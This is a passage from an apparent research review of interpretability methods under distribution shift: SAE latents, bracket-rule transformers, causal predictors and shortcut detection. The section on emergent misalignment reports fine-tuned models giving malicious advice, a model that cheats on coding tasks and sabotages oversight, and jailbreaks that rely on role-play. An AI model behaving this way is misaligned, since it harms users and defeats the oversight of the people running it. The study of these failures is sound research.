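SHIFT could still find some dormant features, because it measures changes in the classifier's error instead of counting changed decisions. For the redundant logit 2a + 3b, the log loss is 0.007 when both features are present and correct. It rises to 0.049 without a and 0.127 without b. Both features would appear in SHIFT's ranking, with b first because it has the larger weight. DIAL+ would select neither, because removing only one of them never changes the answer.

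A feature that the model represents but doesn't use has no measured effect, and neither does a rare feature that is absent from the ranking data. The SAE may have a latent for either one, but SHIFT would discard it before anyone read its description. An analyst could inspect every latent instead, but large dictionaries have millions of them, and most of those with no measured effect are presumably harmless.

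### Latents on unfamiliar data

Even if an analyst finds the right latent, it may stop responding when the data change. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, using either the activations of Gemma-2-9B or the latents of an SAE. For eight of the datasets, they also tested the probes on shifted data, such as text translated into another language or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generally performed better on the shifted data than the SAE probe did.

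There are two possible explanations for the SAE probes' drop in AUC on shifted data. The probes might have used latents for spurious features, or the latents might have been relevant but unreliable on new data. One test of the first explanation was to drop the latents that a language model ranked as least relevant. In two tasks this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

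The second explanation fitted better. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test passages into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text that people used to interpret it.

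SAEs did not help much with familiar data either. When the researchers chose the best method for each dataset by its results on held-out data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly reduced average performance. This is evidence against using SAE latents to detect a property that already has labels. It is weaker evidence against using them to find an unknown property, since a probe cannot do that without labels. However, the punctuation example shows that simple methods can sometimes find unknown properties too.

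### The faithfulness gap

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of why dictionaries can fail on new data. At any layer, a model's activations are larger in some directions than in others. If h is the activation vector, the matrix

M = E[hhᵀ]

records how large they are on average in each direction. The r eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues span what the researchers call the *active subspace*. A distribution shift changes M and can rotate this subspace, while the dictionary stays as training left it.

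Their *faithfulness gap* measures the resulting mismatch:

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

Here Π_new is the matrix that projects onto the active subspace for the new data, and Π_dict is the matrix that projects onto the span of the dictionary's r main directions. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If r = 1, the two subspaces are lines, and Δ = √2·sin θ, where θ is the angle between them. Δ is then zero if the lines coincide and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

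Let L(Π) be the average squared length of the part of h that lies outside a subspace. The researchers prove that

γΔ²/2 ≤ L(Π_dict) − L(Π_new‌) ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)Δ²/2

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M on the new data, and γ is the difference between the r-th eigenvalue and the next. For example, take two dimensions with eigenvalues of 9 and 1, and a dictionary line 30 degrees away from the active one. Then Δ² is 0.5 and both bounds equal 2. The dictionary's line misses 3 units of squared length, which is 2 more than the best possible line misses.

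A further result limits the gap itself. If the dictionary's main directions match the active subspace of the training data exactly, then

Δ ≤ (2/γ_train)·‖M_new − M_train‖

where γ_train is the same difference between eigenvalues on the training data. A small change in M can therefore cause only a small gap, unless γ_train is small too.

The researchers measured the gap for SAEs and for *transcoders*, which are similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input. They used r = 64, which makes the largest possible gap 11.31.

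| Dictionary and model | Training data | Later web text | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, GPT-2 Small | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Transcoder, Pythia-1.4B | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| SAE, GPT-2 Small | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| SAE, Pythia-1.4B | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The two larger shifts widened the gap considerably for transcoders, but most of the gap for SAEs was there before any shift. A random 64-dimensional subspace would have a gap of about 10.8 in GPT-2 and 11.1 in Pythia, so on financial filings the SAEs' main directions matched the active subspace about as well as random ones. This may be partly due to the measure, since the GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 entries in a 768-dimensional space and can represent much that lies outside its 64 main directions.

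Lim and colleagues propose a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new active subspace and then refits it to the new activations. They measured faithfulness by removing the 32 most important latents for each prediction and calculating how far the model's score for its answer fell, where a larger fall indicates a more faithful explanation. The repair raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96 for the GPT-2 transcoder on prompts that induce false answers. Refitting alone raised it to 0.85. Rotation alone lowered it to 0.44 even though it closed the gap completely, so a small gap does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

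The repair takes seconds and needs no labels, but it cannot be done in advance because it needs about 2,000 activations from the new distribution. Two of the tested alternatives can be done in advance. One gives more weight to unusual training examples, and the other retrains the dictionary on text that the model generates. Averaged across the 12 combinations of model, dictionary type and new data, the first raised the faithfulness measure by 0.03 and the second by 0.06, compared with 0.36 for the repair. However, the repair leaves the encoder unchanged, so a latent that does not activate on the French for "living room" would still not activate on it afterwards.

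### Latents that respond to a few words

A latent can also respond to something other than what its name suggests. Researchers often look for latents that are more active on one kind of text than another, and name them after the difference between the texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, they then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated it into ordinary text.

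Across 22 such combinations, between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became more active, including those that responded only weakly. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of each 100 latents showed a large effect, meaning that their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

The researchers used another language model to test 248 of the remaining latents. It had up to ten rounds to write counterexamples, either text without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The test was strict, so a latent that failed it might still partly track reasoning. The study also does not rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents.

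The penalty on active latents helps explain the result. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a simple cue of size 1, such as the word "wait", and a varied pattern that also has a typical size of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions. The pattern's typical size in each direction is then only 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the best sparse code shrinks every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. This reduces the cue to 0.8 but leaves only about 1 per cent of the pattern's squared length. An SAE may therefore represent a simple shortcut better than a complicated core feature that accompanies it, even when the dictionary contains all the right directions.

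### When the model itself changes

OpenAI researchers used an SAE to trace *emergent misalignment* to a few latents. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

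In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 2.1 million latents before and after fine-tuning, using 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. This left ten latents. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

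This differs from a shortcut that fails on new data, because fine-tuning changed the model's parameters while the questions stayed the same. Strengthening the latent changed the original model's behaviour, so it was not an unread feature. Fine-tuning made it more active on the same questions. Some new inputs also activate it strongly, such as *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a character.

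The latent's activation sometimes rose in models that showed no misalignment in the main evaluation. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data were bad, it rose substantially although the model gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Each share was tested on a separate model, so the result does not show that the activation rises before misalignment appears within one training run, and the models with 5 per cent bad data may never have misbehaved. In another experiment, though, the activation rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero for misalignment on the main evaluation, but other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

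Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that produced it. They also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. A developer could do this before releasing a model, but only after fine-tuning it.

Later studies suggest that the relevant directions exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar latents in four open-weight models, and strengthening a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing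 Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model and comparing their effects with those of random directions. Its researchers knew from earlier work what kind of behaviour would emerge, so they could look for personas. Someone without that knowledge would have had to pick the same directions out of everything else the original model represents.

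## Can a model's internals on familiar data predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data?

An analyst may be able to predict that a model will go wrong without identifying the feature responsible. If models that will behave differently on unfamiliar data already differ internally, measuring their internals on familiar data could help predict how each one will behave. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models, whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they could check in full.

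### Two rules that agree in training

The most detailed test appears in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Its researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to answer yes or no to strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to pair with. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j of n, the counting rule requires

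o(n) = c(n)

and the nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The rules disagree about this string:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule gives yes. But at position 3 the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which the researchers call a violation, so the nesting rule gives no.

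Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like "(())", and half satisfied neither, like "()))". The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 unfamiliar strings that satisfied only the counting rule. A model's *nesting score* is the percentage of these strings to which it answers no, so a model that follows the counting rule scores 0 and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100.

The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers used three levels of *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. They trained 15 models for each of the 18 combinations, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

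On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models had a nesting score of 0, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 scored at least 90, but only three scored 100. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it more often than three-layer ones. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could move the score by more than 90 points.

The researchers conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than falling along a continuum. Their figures only partly support this, because just 53 per cent of the models ended with scores of at most 20 or at least 80.

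### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

At each position, an attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each position it can read. These models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked there for heads whose weights separated violations from all the other brackets in a string. In the example above, such a head might give position 3 a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, or position 3 a weight of 0.05 and the others 0.19 each.

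A head qualified if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets. Strings that satisfy both rules contain no violations, so only strings whose answer was "no" could count.

Nearly all the qualifying heads were one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head gives violations more weight in any string. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise gives more weight to brackets that are not violations. Of the models with a qualifying head, 81 per cent had the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent had both.

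Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a qualifying head had a nesting score above 50. Only 68 per cent of the models scoring above 50 had such a head, so its absence was a much weaker guide to a model's score than its presence.

The researchers also compared the pattern with the model's training settings and with general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, that did not use the idea of a violation. The table gives each predictor's AUC for distinguishing nesting models from the others.

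| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has already tested similar models can predict a new model's behaviour best from its settings. Internal measurements are more useful when nobody has tried the model's combination of depth and weight decay.

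These predictions can be made without testing the model itself on unfamiliar data, but other models must be tested on it first. The researchers could use attention statistics as a predictor only after fitting them to models with known nesting scores. They also looked for violations because they knew which two rules were competing.

### Ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted, the researchers made every head give equal weight to all the positions it could read. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. One likely reason is that the model can still compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets with equal weights, and this counting rule gives the right answer on every familiar string.

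The same ablation often changed the nesting score substantially. Across models, its effects on familiar and unfamiliar accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24. Measuring how much a model depended on its attention patterns for familiar strings would therefore have revealed little about how much it depended on them for unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable after a shift.

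Some of the predictive heads worked against the rule they predicted. Ablation lowered the nesting score of models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the rule, but raised the score of models with sign-matching heads. The results were similar when the researchers ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

This contrast appeared when the heads were classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they were classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating heads of either type tended to lower the nesting score. This may be because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently gave more weight to violations on unfamiliar ones. Someone with only familiar data could thus have predicted the rule without being able to tell which heads opposed it.

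It is unclear why a model would develop heads that oppose its own rule. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made these heads more common.

### Turning statements into questions

The researchers also studied 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In a familiar sentence such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", "does" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main clause's auxiliary, so a model can form the question correctly by moving either one to the front. In the unfamiliar sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question still begins with "does", but a model that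 moves the first auxiliary wrongly begins it with "doesn't".

The predictive pattern was a head in the first three layers that gave the main clause's auxiliary a weight above 0.2 on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Its presence predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. From these figures, about 53 models favoured that rule, made up of 45 of the 59 with the head and eight of the 20 without it. Finding the head therefore raises the probability that a model favours the rule only from 67 to 76 per cent, while not finding it lowers the probability to 40 per cent.

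The signal may be weak because the pattern is ambiguous. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to it could be implementing either rule. Ablating the heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The heads may therefore indicate the rule without helping to apply it.

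### A rule that appears only on new strings

Eighteen of the bracket models followed a third rule on the unfamiliar strings, answering yes if the string began with an opening bracket and no if it began with a closing one. Their nesting scores were about 55 because about 55 per cent of these strings began with a closing bracket.

The models could not have been using this *first-symbol heuristic* alone on familiar strings. It accepts every string that satisfies both rules, but also about half of those that satisfy neither, so its accuracy would have been about 75 per cent, whereas the models scored at least 99 per cent. The search for qualifying heads would not have revealed the heuristic, because all 18 models had one layer and no one-layer model had a qualifying head, whether it used the heuristic or counted.

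The researchers hypothesise that a *vestigial circuit* computes the heuristic. The models would have needed this circuit early in training, then learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, the circuit is an example of the suppressed features described earlier.

The evidence for a leftover circuit comes from weight decay and the course of training. All 18 models were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, while all 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned to count. Earlier research suggests weight decay removes circuits a model no longer needs. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also passed through a stage with a nesting score near 55. The researchers examined individual answers at five saved checkpoints of each model. One-layer models that scored between 54 and 56 at those checkpoints almost always decided by the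 first bracket.

This evidence shows less about whether the models suppress the circuit. The researchers did not locate it inside a model, and a simpler arrangement would give the same answers. Let e be 1 if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the first bracket is an opening one and −1 if it is a closing one. Suppose that

logit = 10e + 5f − 8

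Familiar strings that satisfy both rules have a logit of 7, and those that satisfy neither have −3 or −13, so every answer is right. On the unfamiliar strings e is always 1, so the logit is 7 or −3, depending on the first bracket. Nothing suppresses f on familiar strings, but f never changes an answer there because the other terms add up to 2 or −8 and already give the right one. The first bracket is therefore a redundant feature in this arrangement.

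If f is redundant in this way, familiar strings with unequal counts should get a higher logit when they begin with an opening bracket. There would be no such difference if the model suppressed f completely. A developer could therefore distinguish the two cases before any shift by comparing logits on familiar strings, but not by measuring accuracy on them.

Weight decay may not be a general remedy, since similar penalties did not remove the spurious feature in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues.

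### Checking how a model reached an answer

Predicting which rule a model follows does not show which of its answers will be wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers were correct. They worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the correct way to solve the task.

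Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model reached its answer by its usual route. In one task, the model names the country of a given city. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers write down a simple causal account of the task. Here, the city determines the country, and the country determines the answer.
2. They search the activations for a small set of directions that carries the country. If they have found it, copying its values from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another should make the model give the first city's country.
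3. When a new prompt arrives, they record the values in those directions. Suppose that the prompt is about Kyoto and the model answers "Japan".
4. They copy these values into the model's runs on other prompts that it has answered correctly, such as ones about Paris or Lima.
5. The score is the share of those runs that now produce "Japan".

With k runs, the score is

(1/k) Σ 1[answer of run i after copying = original answer]

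where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A high score means that the copied values are enough to produce the answer, whatever else the prompt contains. A low score suggests that the answer came from somewhere else, such as an irrelevant detail of the prompt.

The method tests how the model reaches an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If the model had wrongly stored "Korea" as Kyoto's country and answered "Korea", every run might switch to "Korea", which would give a score of 1.

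*Value probing* uses the same directions but takes less computing at the time of use. The researchers train a linear classifier to identify the country from the values in those directions, again using prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any country. If it gives Japan 95 per cent, the method treats the model's answer as reliable, but if it gives Japan 40 per cent and China 35 per cent, the stored value is unclear and the answer is more doubtful.

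Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe, trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table gives each method's AUC for one of the two changes to each task. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
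|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Pick the name that appears only once | Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country | Example cities all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

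Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. Huang and colleagues report that it raised average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Value probing was generally weaker, but it beat both confidence and the ordinary probe on prices in a different currency.

Performance on familiar prompts did not predict how robust the methods were. On the price task, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.96 and counterfactual simulation had 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86.

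The city task shows the same contrast as the shift grows. When both example cities in the prompt came from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The best confidence score's AUC fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

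### When a predictor has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues conclude that features that cause the model's answers are the most robust predictors, but in the bracket study, some of the best predictors opposed the behaviour they predicted. The results are compatible because the studies predict different things.

The bracket study compares models, using one predictor value for each. A head can be a good marker of nesting if the training that leads a model to nest also tends to produce that head, whether the head helps the model apply the rule, works against it or has no effect. Huang and colleagues compare prompts given to the same model. They need a signal that changes when the model's usual procedure fails, so a feature that takes part in that procedure is a natural candidate. A feature that is only correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts may not stay correlated when the prompts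 change.

A representation can strongly affect a model's answer but be a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues found some representations like this in early layers, and suggest that the model computes them easily even when it later makes a mistake.

The shifts also differed. A new currency symbol leaves the right procedure for comparing prices unchanged, so a mechanism found on familiar prompts is still the one to check. On the unfamiliar bracket strings, two procedures that agree on familiar strings give different answers, so an ablation on familiar strings could not show which one the model would follow.

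### Simplified models that match only in training

Researchers often try to predict a model's behaviour by studying a simpler version of it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on new data.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict which type of closing bracket came next in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on new structures of the same depth, and right about 75 per cent of the time on deeper nesting.

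The researchers then simplified the vectors that a second-layer head compares to set its attention weights. When they kept only the four directions in which these vectors varied most, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the original on nearly all the familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different prediction. Anyone who judged the original by the simplified model would therefore have underestimated its accuracy on new structures.

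Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the position with the highest weight, led to the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original well on new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it did not reproduce some of the original's failures.

The method that keeps the main directions is poorly suited to finding dormant features because it ranks directions by how much they vary on familiar data, not by how they affect the output. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features vary little because they are rare or hard to compute, but still matter for generalisation. With eight directions, the simplified model preserved a coarse distinction between odd and even depths, but it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Some of the information needed at those depths was therefore probably in the discarded directions.

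The gap also appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Their simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One head seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions, the simplified and original models agreed on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61 per cent in another language. The gap was not clear on more deeply nested Java code, possibly because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. All of these models were small, with at most four layers.

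### What would have to hold for large models

The bracket study needed many comparable models, each tested on unfamiliar strings. A developer with one large model would have to find a marker in smaller models and assume that it predicts the same behaviour in the large one. The bracket results give reason for caution about this assumption, because the AUC of the qualifying head fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for models that differed from the others only in depth or weight decay.

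The marker would also have to remain present when the model is retrained. Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained language models of several sizes from different starting weights (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026). Attention heads in the middle layers varied most between runs, more so in deeper models. Weight decay made the heads considerably more stable. A marker based on one kind of head could therefore be missing from the next version of a model even if the model's behaviour had not changed. Most studies of circuits cannot rule this out because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, they examine a single model and often a single checkpoint.

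A measure of a whole layer may carry over to unfamiliar data better than a pattern in one head. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured how widely an image classifier's final activations spread out within each class. In small networks, a narrow spread on familiar classes predicted poor results when the researchers reused the activations to recognise new classes. They then used the measure to predict whether the older or newer version of publicly available classifiers would do better on a new dataset. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent), whereas choosing the version with higher accuracy on familiar images was right in only 37 per cent.

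That is a fairer test of scale than the bracket models, but the comparison makes the measure look better than it is. The measure picked the older version for all but one of the architectures it could be used on, and according to the paper's results, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The measure also did not work for every kind of shift, as ordinary accuracy was the best predictor on noisy or pixelated images of familiar classes.

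Varied training data can make internal comparisons more informative. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, trained 48 image classifiers on three styles of picture and tested them on a fourth. The styles were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each class and training style, they identified the part of the network that produced the prediction. Their score is

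average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

where each comparison is between two styles. If a classifier uses similar circuits for dogs in photographs and in paintings, but different circuits for dogs and horses, its score is high.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the fourth style, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on the training styles. When Banerjee and colleagues used only one training style, the correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52 across their tests, because there was no second style to compare it with. So a developer would need training data that already varies in a relevant way. Even then, the score ranks whole models and does not show whether a particular answer is right.

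*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, holds that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that attention analysis fails on all three counts. The bracket study is a counterexample on prediction, at least for small models and a known pair of rules. Lee and colleagues are right, though, that this is not yet a general method. The bracket study's own researchers expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and interpretable patterns to be harder to find when the possible rules are unknown.

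Counterfactual simulation needs a causal account of the task and a set of answers known to be correct, but not a population of models. Huang and colleagues argue that a partial account can be enough. For the exam questions, they knew something about how the model selects an option but not how it determines which one is right. On questions with a misleading extra option, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.81, only slightly better than the model's own confidence at 0.77.

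## Can a shift be simulated in advance, and what would still be missed?

A developer can create unfamiliar data, or the internal states it would produce, and observe how the model behaves instead of predicting it. The hard part is choosing what to change. The developer can use a language model or the classifier's own weights to choose changes to the inputs, or can change the model's internal features instead.

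### Editing a pattern out of the text

*UNMASK* automates the choice for text classifiers. Its main test used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model read batches of these pairs without their labels and proposed surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the second sentence.

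The first round produced 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code. They then split the examples into two sets and kept only the patterns associated with a label in both. From these they chose ten, based on how strong the association was, how many examples the pattern covered and how reliably it indicated the label.

An association between a pattern and a label in the data does not show that a classifier uses the pattern. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. They used code to confirm that the pattern was gone and a second language model to check that the right answer had not changed. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the right answer. If a classifier relies on the pattern, removing it should lower the probability the classifier gives to the associated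 label.

The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.5 | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Leaves open | 3.3 | 11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
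| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| One sentence has a word like "all", the other a word like "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The rewrites confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. The researchers take the bottom row as evidence that a model may ignore even a strong association. But the average fall in that row was almost as large as the fall for negation, which was confirmed. The pattern in the bottom row was so rare that the researchers had only 27 usable rewrites, which gave them about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Rare features can therefore be hard to confirm even after someone has proposed them.

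The method found no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "superb". Removing these words changed the probability by less than one point on average. The researchers consider this the right result, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. But each rewrite had to preserve the sentiment, so another negative phrase would usually have replaced "terrible". A classifier that relied entirely on a list of negative words could therefore have passed the test.

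The confirmed patterns helped repair the classifiers. On HANS, a test set in which shared words often suggest the wrong answer, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from about 52 to 65 per cent. For toxic comments, the researchers used the patterns to build balanced groups for last-layer retraining. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent in earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues that used human labels for the groups.

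*UNMASK* can find only patterns that a line of code can test, which excludes most shortcuts involving topic or style. A rewrite changes more than the target pattern. When several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all, so the measured fall may overstate the effect of any one. The screening step also needs training examples that contradict the shortcut.

### Finding shortcuts in a classifier's weights

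*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that does not need contradictory examples. For images, it uses a model such as CLIP, which converts pictures and text into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a dog". BEE adds a linear classifier with one weight vector per class and starts each vector at the embedding of the class's name. Training then moves the vectors towards whatever else helps to predict the classes. If photographs of fire trucks often include firefighters, the "fire truck" vector moves towards "firemen".

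To get candidate concepts, the researchers generate captions for the training images and extract key phrases. They use a language model to remove phrases that name a class or something closely related to it. If w_k is the trained vector for class k and v_c the embedding of concept c, the concept's score for that class is

w_k·v_c − the smallest value of w_j·v_c over all classes j

A concept scores highly if it is much closer to one class than to another. The method sorts the concepts by score and keeps those above the point where the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply.

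For ImageNet, the researchers tested three of the resulting concepts by generating 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the concept added. They checked by hand that the pictures showed the intended content.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct, animal alone | Correct, concept added | Wrong class suggested by the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
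| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The classifier often predicted a fire truck when there was none in the picture. Adding a second subject might lower accuracy by itself, but it would not explain why this particular error was so common. Other ImageNet classifiers had the same weakness to different degrees. Adding firemen lowered accuracy on peafowl from 100 per cent to 30.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and to 81.5 per cent for a newer model, Swin-B.

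It is less certain that the method detects what training changed. The score uses the final weights without subtracting their starting values, so it may include associations that existed before training, such as the one between "firemen" and "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally separate associations in the new dataset from those already in the pretrained model. Failures in classifiers trained without CLIP suggest that ImageNet is at least partly responsible for these associations. Comparing each concept's score before and after training would be a more direct check.

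Their most relevant experiment removed every contradictory example from the training data, so that all waterbirds appeared on water and all landbirds on land. An ordinary linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 43.2 per cent. Penalising the classifier for placing any of the concepts they had found closer to one class than to the other raised this to 57.9 per cent, while a penalty using random concepts unrelated to the classes raised it to only 46.6 per cent. The penalty also raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6 to 31.3 per cent for toxic comments, but only from 9.6 to 10.4 per cent for celebrity photographs.

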